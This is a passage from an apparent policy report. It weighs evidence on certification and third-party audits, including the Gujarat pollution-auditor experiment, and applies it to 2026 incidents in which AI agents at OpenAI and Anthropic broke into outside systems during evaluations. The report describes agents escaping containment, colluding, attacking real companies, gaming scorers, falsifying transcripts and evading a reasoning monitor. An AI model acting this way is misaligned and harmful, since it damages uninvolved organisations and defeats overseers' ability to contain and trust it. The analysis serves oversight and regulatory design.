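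The case also involved deliberate fraud, which many AI developers may never commit, and one notorious case cannot show how often auditors misreport. TÜV worked much like an auditor at the two lowest assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, which are not meant to catch deliberate deception. Announcing visits in advance would have been far less of a problem with an honest client.

But an honest AI developer may lack knowledge that PIP had. PIP's managers knew what was in their implants, so an auditor who got past the concealment could find out too. The developer of the port system could give an auditor access to every record and building and still not know what the system had learned to do.

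## Measured effects of management systems and outside auditors

The PIP case shows how a certifier can miss a fraud, but one case can't show whether certified companies are usually safer than others, or how often auditors leave out what they find. Researchers have studied both questions with data on hundreds or thousands of firms. Most of this work concerns older standards related to ISO/IEC 42001, especially ISO 9001 for quality management and ISO 14001 for environmental management.

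### Better-run firms may be the ones that certify

A simple comparison of certified and uncertified firms can mislead because well-managed firms may be more likely to get certified, a problem researchers call selection. Suppose a region has 100 factories. Thirty have careful managers and two injuries a year each, and 70 have careless managers and five injuries a year each. If 20 of the careful factories and 10 of the careless ones get certified, the certified factories average 3 injuries a year and the others about 4.6. The certified factories have about a third fewer injuries, even though certification prevented none.

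One remedy is matching. A researcher uses records of each firm's size, industry and history to estimate how likely it was to seek a certificate, then compares each certified firm with an uncertified firm that has a similar estimate. This accounts for differences that appear in the records, but a manager's carefulness is often not recorded.

Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied ISO 9001 in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 California companies. Companies that adopted the standard were far less likely to go out of business than matched companies without it. Among the survivors, adopters also grew faster in sales, jobs and pay. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

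Selection may partly explain the result on survival. A company that expects to close next year has little reason to pay for a certificate, and its records may not yet show that it is in trouble. Adopters were also unusual, since only about 0.6% of companies in Levine and Toffel's matching data adopted ISO 9001 in an average year. The small effect on injuries is less surprising, because ISO 9001 is meant to make products consistent and affects workers' safety only indirectly.

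*From Quality Control to Labor Protection* looks for the same effect across 92 countries from 1993 to 2012. A 1% increase in a country's ISO 9001 certificates was associated with a 0.04% fall in its occupational injury rate. At that rate, doubling the certificates would correspond to an injury rate about 2.7% lower. The association was stronger where legal protection of workers' rights was weak. But national totals don't show whether injuries fell at the certified firms. A country might gain both certificates and safer machinery because its exports were growing.

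### Pollution at certified sites

ISO 14001 is a better test of whether a management system improves what it is meant to manage. In *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied over 3,000 facilities classed as major pollution sources under US clean-air law. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even though Potoski and Prakash considered the standard's monitoring and penalties weak.

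In a companion article on nearly 3,700 facilities, Potoski and Prakash found that certified sites complied with the law better than they would have without certification. They controlled for each site's past compliance and tried to correct for the possibility that its performance had influenced its decision to seek certification. This correction is only as reliable as their model of why sites seek certification, which nobody can fully check.

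Other researchers have been less optimistic. *Which types of environmental management systems are related to greater environmental improvements* (2020) cites studies on both sides of the question of whether these systems help, and notes that the vast majority of facilities with all or part of such a system have no outside certification. A study that compares certified sites with uncertified ones can therefore include many sites with similar systems in both groups, which would make the systems' effect look smaller than it is.

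Certified sites also differ in how far they follow their own procedures. A site might write a procedure for maintaining its filters shortly before an audit and ignore it until the auditor returns. Researchers call this gap between certificate and practice "decoupling". In a study of symbolic adoption, Ferrón Vílchez (2016) discusses facility-level research in which certified and uncertified sites did not differ significantly in overall environmental performance. Certified sites performed better than comparable uncertified sites only if they had implemented ISO 14001 well.

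This could mean the procedures work when people follow them. It could also be selection again, because a careful site may both follow its procedures and pollute less for other reasons. Either way, a customer can learn little from the certificate, because sites that follow their procedures and sites that don't both hold it.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) describes an extreme case. In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met SA8000, a standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers. Locked emergency exits and barred windows, both clear violations of the standard, trapped some of them.

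### Planning that the law requires

A legal duty reduces selection bias because plants cannot choose whether it applies to them. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied laws in 14 US states that required plants to review their production and plan how to reduce toxic pollution, but did not prescribe how or by how much. Coglianese and Lazer analyse this kind of rule, which, like California's SB 53, has each company write its own plan.

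Bennear compared just over 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without these laws. Plants that had to plan cut their total releases of toxic chemicals by more than other plants and were more likely to prevent pollution at its source, for example by replacing a toxic solvent. Among the studies without random assignment, this is the best evidence that process duties can improve results.

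The comparison has two weaknesses. First, states that choose to pass such laws may differ from other states in ways that also affect pollution. Second, the data come from plants' own reports to the Toxics Release Inventory. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring by regulators could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures. That study also found strong evidence that pollution-prevention programs can affect releases. Still, a plant that must show progress against its own plan has a reason to overstate its reductions.

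### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Researchers can avoid selection bias by choosing by lottery which plants get a new audit system. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues did this over two years with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor spent about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The formal safeguards were strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no audit firm could serve a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to work as an auditor.

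But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, while plants paid about 24,000 ($480) on average. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers left 240 in the old system and made four changes for the other 233:

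- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

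To score an auditor, the researchers subtracted the college's reading for each pollutant from the auditor's and divided the result by that pollutant's standard deviation (a measure of how much readings vary). They averaged these scores for water and for air, then averaged the two. A score of zero meant that the auditor and the college agreed on average, while a negative score meant that the auditor had reported too little pollution.

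### Readings just below the limit

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured a sample of plants in the old system, without telling the auditors that they might do so. The table compares the two sets of readings. The second row combines estimates from regressions by Duflo and colleagues, so its figures are approximate.

| Share of readings | Old system: auditors | Old system: re-measurement | New system: auditors | New system: re-measurement |
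|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airborne particles at 75% to 100% of the legal limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |
| All pollutants at or below the limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |

The limit for particles in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported readings between 112.5 and 150 for nearly three-quarters of plants, low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had, which suggests that some auditors wrote down a convenient number without measuring anything.

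Across all pollutants, about 44% of the re-measured readings exceeded the limit, but only about 16% of the auditors' readings did, so the auditors' reports left out almost two-thirds of the violations.

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29 percentage points to 5. Particle readings still clustered just below the limit, which shows that some false reporting continued. The auditors' average score rose from about −0.30 to −0.09, so under-reporting fell by roughly 70%.

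In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more violations at plants in the new system, so a different set of auditors can't explain the improvement. Firms that had filed numbers that suited the clients paying them were evidently able to report violations when their pay did not depend on the client.

### Cleaner water at the dirtiest plants

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at the plants. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average in plants under the new system. One measure of pollution, biochemical oxygen demand, indicates how much oxygen waste water will take from a river. Its standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water received no further treatment, and the limit was 30. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations in that measure would be about 43 milligrams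 per litre.

Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the small fall in air pollution could have been due to chance. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could also have been due to chance. The plants that cut their pollution were mostly the dirtiest ones, and they often remained above the limit.

The way the regulator enforced pollution limits probably explains this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by up to half, but in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it more than tenfold. Honest reports therefore gave mainly the very dirty plants a reason to spend money on cutting pollution. Honest audits of AI companies would similarly change little if nobody acted on the results.

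The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when payment for accuracy began, but this evidence is weaker because the payment was not randomly assigned to auditors. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the fall in pollution. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They thought those readings were genuine, since the same plants had polluted heavily before. They also warned that the effects might fade over time, for example if the colleges began colluding with the auditors.

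The new system cost about $1,300 more per plant, including what the plants spent on cleaning up. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the benefits at $7,300.

An AI regulator could adopt the lottery and the central pool under any architecture, but re-measurement would be harder. The colleges knew how to measure particles, and a plant's emissions would normally be much the same ten days later. A second team could repeat a test on a stored copy of the port system, but by then the copy running the cranes would have changed.

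### What affects the number of violations auditors report

Short and colleagues studied a much larger set of audits but did not run an experiment. They used records of 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009, from one of the world's largest firms that check working conditions for brands and retailers. Auditors looked for violations such as child labour, excessive hours and blocked fire exits, and found an average of 6.5 per audit. Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory over time, so lasting differences between factories could not distort the results.

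When the factory or its agent paid, auditors reported about 8% fewer violations than when the buyer paid. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer violations than teams that didn't. Teams reported 0.14 more violations per audit for each additional course in auditing skills that their best-trained member had taken. A graduate degree made no clear difference. Teams with at least one woman reported 5% to 7% more violations than all-male teams.

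These records can't show the true number of violations, because no one re-measured them. A team with a returning auditor might report fewer violations because the auditor has grown friendly with the managers or keeps looking in the same places, or because the factory has fixed the problems that auditor found earlier. Short and colleagues allowed for such fixes by adjusting for the number of audits each factory had already had, since violations fell with each audit. The audit firm assigned its staff mainly by language and availability, so it is unlikely to have systematically sent lenient auditors to better factories.

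Who pays has a much smaller effect in the supply-chain audits than Gujarat's reform had. Comparing the two directly is risky because the industries and measures differ, but the difference fits what Duflo and colleagues argue about their four changes. They argue that paying auditors from a pool still leaves them a reason to be lenient if plants can choose their auditors, and that higher pay without checks gives them no reason to do more work. In the supply-chain audits, buyers nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory had fewer ways to shop for a lenient auditor.

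Surprise visits also made less difference than the PIP case might suggest. Auditors found about 0.2 more violations per audit when they came unannounced, a difference that could have been chance. The value of surprise probably depends on what the auditor is looking for, since staff can move drums of gel before an announced visit more easily than they can add a missing emergency exit.

*Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014), a summary of an earlier version of the research, says that the findings support rotating auditors and having someone other than the audited company pay them. The result on training gives some support to the specialist endorsements that Brundage and colleagues suggest for AI auditors.

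### AI outcomes that a study could count

Apart from the supply-chain audits, these studies measured outcomes that existed whether or not a firm had a management system, such as injuries and chimney emissions. A college can measure those emissions without reading the plant's procedures. None of the studies concerns ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST's framework, so their results are only indirect evidence about AI standards.

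A study of an AI standard would need an outcome of the same kind. Reported incidents are the most obvious choice, now that several laws require companies to report them, but the number of reports depends on how well a company detects incidents. Suppose one company has 10 containment failures in a year and notices eight, while another has 20 and notices four. The first company is safer but reports twice as many failures. Researchers comparing data breaches at companies with and without ISO/IEC 27001 would face the same problem, since a good security system should help a company notice breaches.

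Containment failures would be a better measure if someone other than the developer could detect them. An outside auditor could place decoys on the network and count how many training runs touched them, or an organization that an agent had broken into could supply its logs. Both methods would work for the port system as well as for a language model. Researchers would need to know how many runs each company did and what the agents could reach, because a company that tests more has more chances to fail.

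In AI, the closest equivalent to the re-measurement in Gujarat is repeating an evaluation. A second team could run the same test on the same version of a model and compare its results with the developer's report. This would catch a developer that exaggerated its scores or reported only its best run, but not a flaw in the test or a model that behaved well only when it was being tested, because both teams would get the same wrong answer.

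Researchers could also count injuries and collisions per million operating hours for the port system. Those figures would be weak evidence of the chance of a much rarer disaster. Researchers cannot yet directly measure whether a system has learned something that would make it dangerous in an untested situation.

Even with a good measure, there are too few frontier developers to study whether certification reduces severe incidents. Suppose 10% of uncertified developers have a severe incident each year, and certification halves that to 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need to follow about 430 certified and 430 uncertified developers for a year. SB 53's framework duty applies to far fewer companies than that.

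Researchers could instead count smaller, more frequent events, such as agents' attempts to open forbidden connections. They would then have to show that companies with fewer of these attempts also have fewer severe incidents. The Gujarat researchers did not need this step because they measured the pollution itself.

Ordinary companies that use AI would be easier to study, since many more of them could seek an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. If several hundred applied in the same year and a certifier could take only half of them at first, it could choose that half by lottery. Until the rest were certified, researchers could compare the two groups on errors in loan decisions or injuries in warehouses.

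## The 2026 agent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

Frontier developers are too few for a statistical study, so evidence about their process duties has to come from individual failures. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organizations' computers during testing. Both companies had published safety frameworks, held certificates of some kind and worked with outside evaluators.

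| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems during an evaluation; Anthropic does not find out until August |
| 26 May | Agents in training at OpenAI have gained internet access that OpenAI did not intend |
| 27 June and 5 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises alerts about agents under test |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations |
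| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects the attack to its agents, tells Hugging Face and informs the public |
| 23–30 July | Anthropic reviews its own evaluations, finds three break-ins dating back to April and discloses them |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish reports on the Hugging Face attack |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses the January break-in |

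### Three warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could find and exploit flaws in software. To see their full ability, OpenAI switched off safeguards that customers' versions have and relied on a sealed environment to contain the models. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents reached the internet and left messages for one another by misusing a shared internal service that supplied them with software packages.

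*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, because many had impossible tasks and hoped to trick the scorer. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hiding the solutions better would not have removed the agents' main motive.

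OpenAI's figures also point to the impossible tasks. No model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700.

OpenAI had three chances to notice the problem earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert and responders traced the activity to the evaluation, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents overloaded the shared service, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it without the flaws they knew about. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the next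 day agents reached the internet again by another route.

The first two columns of the table come from OpenAI's report. Matching each failure to a duty and judging how well staff had carried out that duty required interpretation, and OpenAI might classify some rows differently. The NIST guidance was voluntary.

| Failure | What detected it | Duty that already covered it | Missing, not carried out, or without effect |
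|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in training exchange messages and reach the internet in May | An internal team | NIST's AI framework: respond to previously unknown risks | Not carried out: in early July the leaders of incident response still did not understand the messaging |
| The evaluation continues after 27 June | A security monitoring tool | NIST's AI framework: deactivate a failing system | Not carried out: staff investigated but let the run continue |
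| Agents take over the shared service, then find a way out through its replacement | An alert on 5 July for the takeover; the next alert came on 19 July | NIST's SP 800-61: contain an incident and recover from it | Carried out without effect: staff fixed the known flaws and agents found another |
| Agents attack Hugging Face for three days | Hugging Face; OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned attacks on its own systems | SB 53: a framework must address models that get around oversight during internal use | Partly missing: OpenAI had focused its monitoring of models' reasoning on internal coding, not research |

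Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarized the report as showing that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. But the decision of 27 June is easier to understand given that the agents' task was to hack something, so an alert about hacking could look like the test working as planned. Staff needed a rule for telling an agent doing its task from one that had strayed from it. OpenAI now accepts that such behaviour does not always fit its existing categories of safety or security incident.

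### Anthropic's open internet connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 evaluation runs. All three break-ins took place in evaluations built by Irregular, one of Anthropic's outside evaluators. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the connection was open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew.

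Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It recognized that the company was real but continued the attack, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, one of them a security company's, and used the credentials it obtained there to gain further access. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

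Here too, the first two columns give Anthropic's account and the last two are a judgement.

| Failure | What detected it | Duty that already covered it | Missing, not carried out, or without effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's test machines have an open internet connection | Anthropic's review in July | ISO/IEC 42001: settle responsibilities with suppliers and check their services | Not carried out: the two companies misunderstood each other and did not properly check the connection |
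| Models attack real systems and nobody stops them | The same review; the two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed nothing | ISO/IEC 42001: monitor the system in operation | Partly missing: Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts, after the runs had ended |
| Audits before release do not reveal that models would behave this way | Anthropic's analysis after the incidents | NIST's AI framework: evaluate systems regularly for safety risks | Carried out without effect: no test had combined mixed signs of reality with a task that had no permitted solution |
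| The first review misses the January break-in | Staff gathering transcripts for METR | ISO/IEC 42001: find the cause of a failure and check the correction | Carried out with partial effect: the search left out some runs that had internet access |

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts after the fourth discovery. Anthropic found no other case as serious.

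Anthropic also corrected its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). It based this on Claude's written reasoning, in which Claude repeatedly described the internet as simulated. In September Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on the model's stated beliefs. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and added evidence that the internet was real. The model's behaviour changed little until the evidence became unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

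The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so checking for an open connection would not have helped.

### Whether the certificates covered the failed evaluations

Neither company has published evidence that the failed activities were part of a system certified to ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI may not hold that certificate. It lists its security certificates for business products, but the attack began in a research environment and, by OpenAI's account, did not affect products or customer data.

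Whether the incidents reflect on Anthropic's certified system depends on the certificate's unpublished scope. If the scope includes evaluations at partners, the supplier controls failed within a certified system. If it covers only commercial products, the auditors had no reason to examine Irregular's test machines, and the incidents are not evidence of how well the certified system works.

It is fairer to criticise the published frameworks, because they are meant to cover dangerous behaviour inside the company. Before the July disclosures, Anthropic had already set a goal in its safety roadmap that its models should not autonomously cause harm. That goal covered the incidents, but staff still had to turn it into a check on one network connection.

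### What outsiders could examine

Wijk and Cotra of METR, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a research group that was contracting with METR, spent six days at OpenAI and studied the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI chose the dates they could cover, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

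Wijk and colleagues examined the agents' behaviour. They did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, its planned repairs or the earlier incidents in training. A process auditor would have wanted to know why staff let the run continue on 27 June and who approved the restart on 7 July. Wijk and colleagues also write that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in. This worry affected some of their drafting choices, though they stand by their conclusions.

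The agents had also tried to falsify the evidence by working on ways to change their own transcripts, much as PIP's staff deleted purchases from a database before audits. Wijk and colleagues found successful, small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. Auditors should still prefer logs that the agent cannot access. Wijk and colleagues also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. According to the National Law Review, the federal practices of October 2026 recommend that people verify the key facts and that models from a different family cross-check them.

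According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to go further and examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

Anthropic has since offered better terms. Its September agreement with METR runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and covers staff and transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, in October it gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk teams. They may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in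 Anthropic's Risk Report* under earlier terms. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

METR's 5 November report on Anthropic covered the use of AI in research and was separate from the investigation of the break-ins, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express.

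In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, noted that the April incident had gone undetected for roughly three months. The office objected that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. This is one legislator's criticism, not the finding of an inquiry, but the January break-in, which Anthropic missed for about seven months, strengthens it.

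### Two readings of the same events

A critic can say that process controls failed at their main purpose. OpenAI had alerts, responders and a recovery procedure, and its agents still attacked another company. Hugging Face caught the attack first and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Anthropic investigated only after a competitor's disclosure. Several of the duties in the two tables already existed on paper, so more of the same kind might not have helped.

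A defender of process-based standards can point to how the companies responded. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and the public a day later. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the first day of its review, notified the victims it could reach, published an unflattering correction and gave METR access. Both companies had kept records detailed enough to reconstruct events weeks or months later. Without Anthropic's transcripts, its victims might never have learned who had broken in, since the first two it reached had not noticed the intrusions.

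The defender is right that record-keeping was useful, because the records helped the companies investigate and correct the failures. It is less clear that process duties led to the disclosures. Hugging Face's announcement put pressure on OpenAI, and OpenAI's put pressure on Anthropic. SB 53 did not clearly require either company to report a loss of control that injured nobody. The prevention duties depended on people recognizing an unfamiliar danger in time, and they did not.

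### Organizational and technical repairs

As its first organizational repairs, OpenAI shut down work with the research model's family by 23 July and stopped all training and use of the model itself on 25 July. It is now writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams respond, and who may pause or restart work. If staff receive a severe alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, whereas the default on 27 June was to continue.

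Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes similar pauses in evaluations and in higher-risk training. Anthropic has asked partners that test pre-release models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to check before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to confirm that every task can be solved. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, but this was part of an effort that began in April, not a response to the incidents. That effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by partners.

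The technical fixes concern containment and monitoring. OpenAI is adding separate layers of network isolation, stronger barriers between agents and the computers they run on, decoys, and monitors that check the models' reasoning and actions. Anthropic has strengthened its isolation and built a monitor that can block an agent's action before it takes effect. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, and Anthropic says its live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents. Both claims rest on the companies' own tests, on incidents they already understand. Another of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led that monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

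People can also fail to act on correct warnings. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed such warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, much as OpenAI's staff had let the June run continue.

Most of the organizational repairs would work for the maker of the port system. Its staff could have the authority to pause a crane, and its partners could check that a test yard's network was closed. A thirty-minute delay would be far too long if the crane was moving towards someone, so the machine would need to stop before staff investigated. Checking that tasks can be solved would carry over well, since a planner told to put a container in a blocked bay might also look for a dangerous way to do it.

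Network isolation would suit the port system during testing, though a working crane needs some connections. Monitors that read written reasoning would not work, because the system produces none. It also takes no instructions in words, so the company could not use Anthropic's advice to tell models "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming they have no access. The company would have to build the limit into the controls or the rewards.

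Agents can also pick up unwanted habits during training. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed their surroundings during one of the training runs behind the research model, because this sometimes earned a reward. In February Anthropic had discarded three days of training on another model after seeing it exploit flaws in its rewards. The port system never stops training, so its developer would need to watch for such habits in every port.

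### Safety cases before training

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that safety cases should precede further large training runs. Staff would have to argue from evidence that a run was safe enough before starting it.

Suppose OpenAI had needed a safety case before resuming its evaluations on 7 July. The main claim might have been that the agents would not harm anyone outside the company, and it could have rested on three others: the agents could not reach the internet, staff would stop them in time if they did, and the models were unlikely to try. By then OpenAI had evidence against all three. Agents had reached the internet in May, staff had let a run continue after the June alert, and the agents had just taken over the shared service. A reviewer who saw all this evidence together might well have refused the restart. But the leaders of incident response did not yet understand the messaging,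 and a safety case written without that information could have looked sound.

The case would also have had to account for the number of agents. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands. If each of 30,000 agents had a one-in-100,000 chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escaped would be 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26%. That calculation assumes the agents act independently, but these agents shared what they had discovered.

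A safety case for a training run is harder to write than one for a finished system, because the run will produce abilities the developer has not yet tested. The developer could use evidence from earlier models and set points at which training stops until reviewers have approved an updated case. For the port system, this might happen after every thousand hours of learning, or sooner if the system attempted a movement outside its permitted area. The Nimrod review found that a team can write a worthless safety case, so someone other than the team that wants to continue should decide whether the updated case is good enough.
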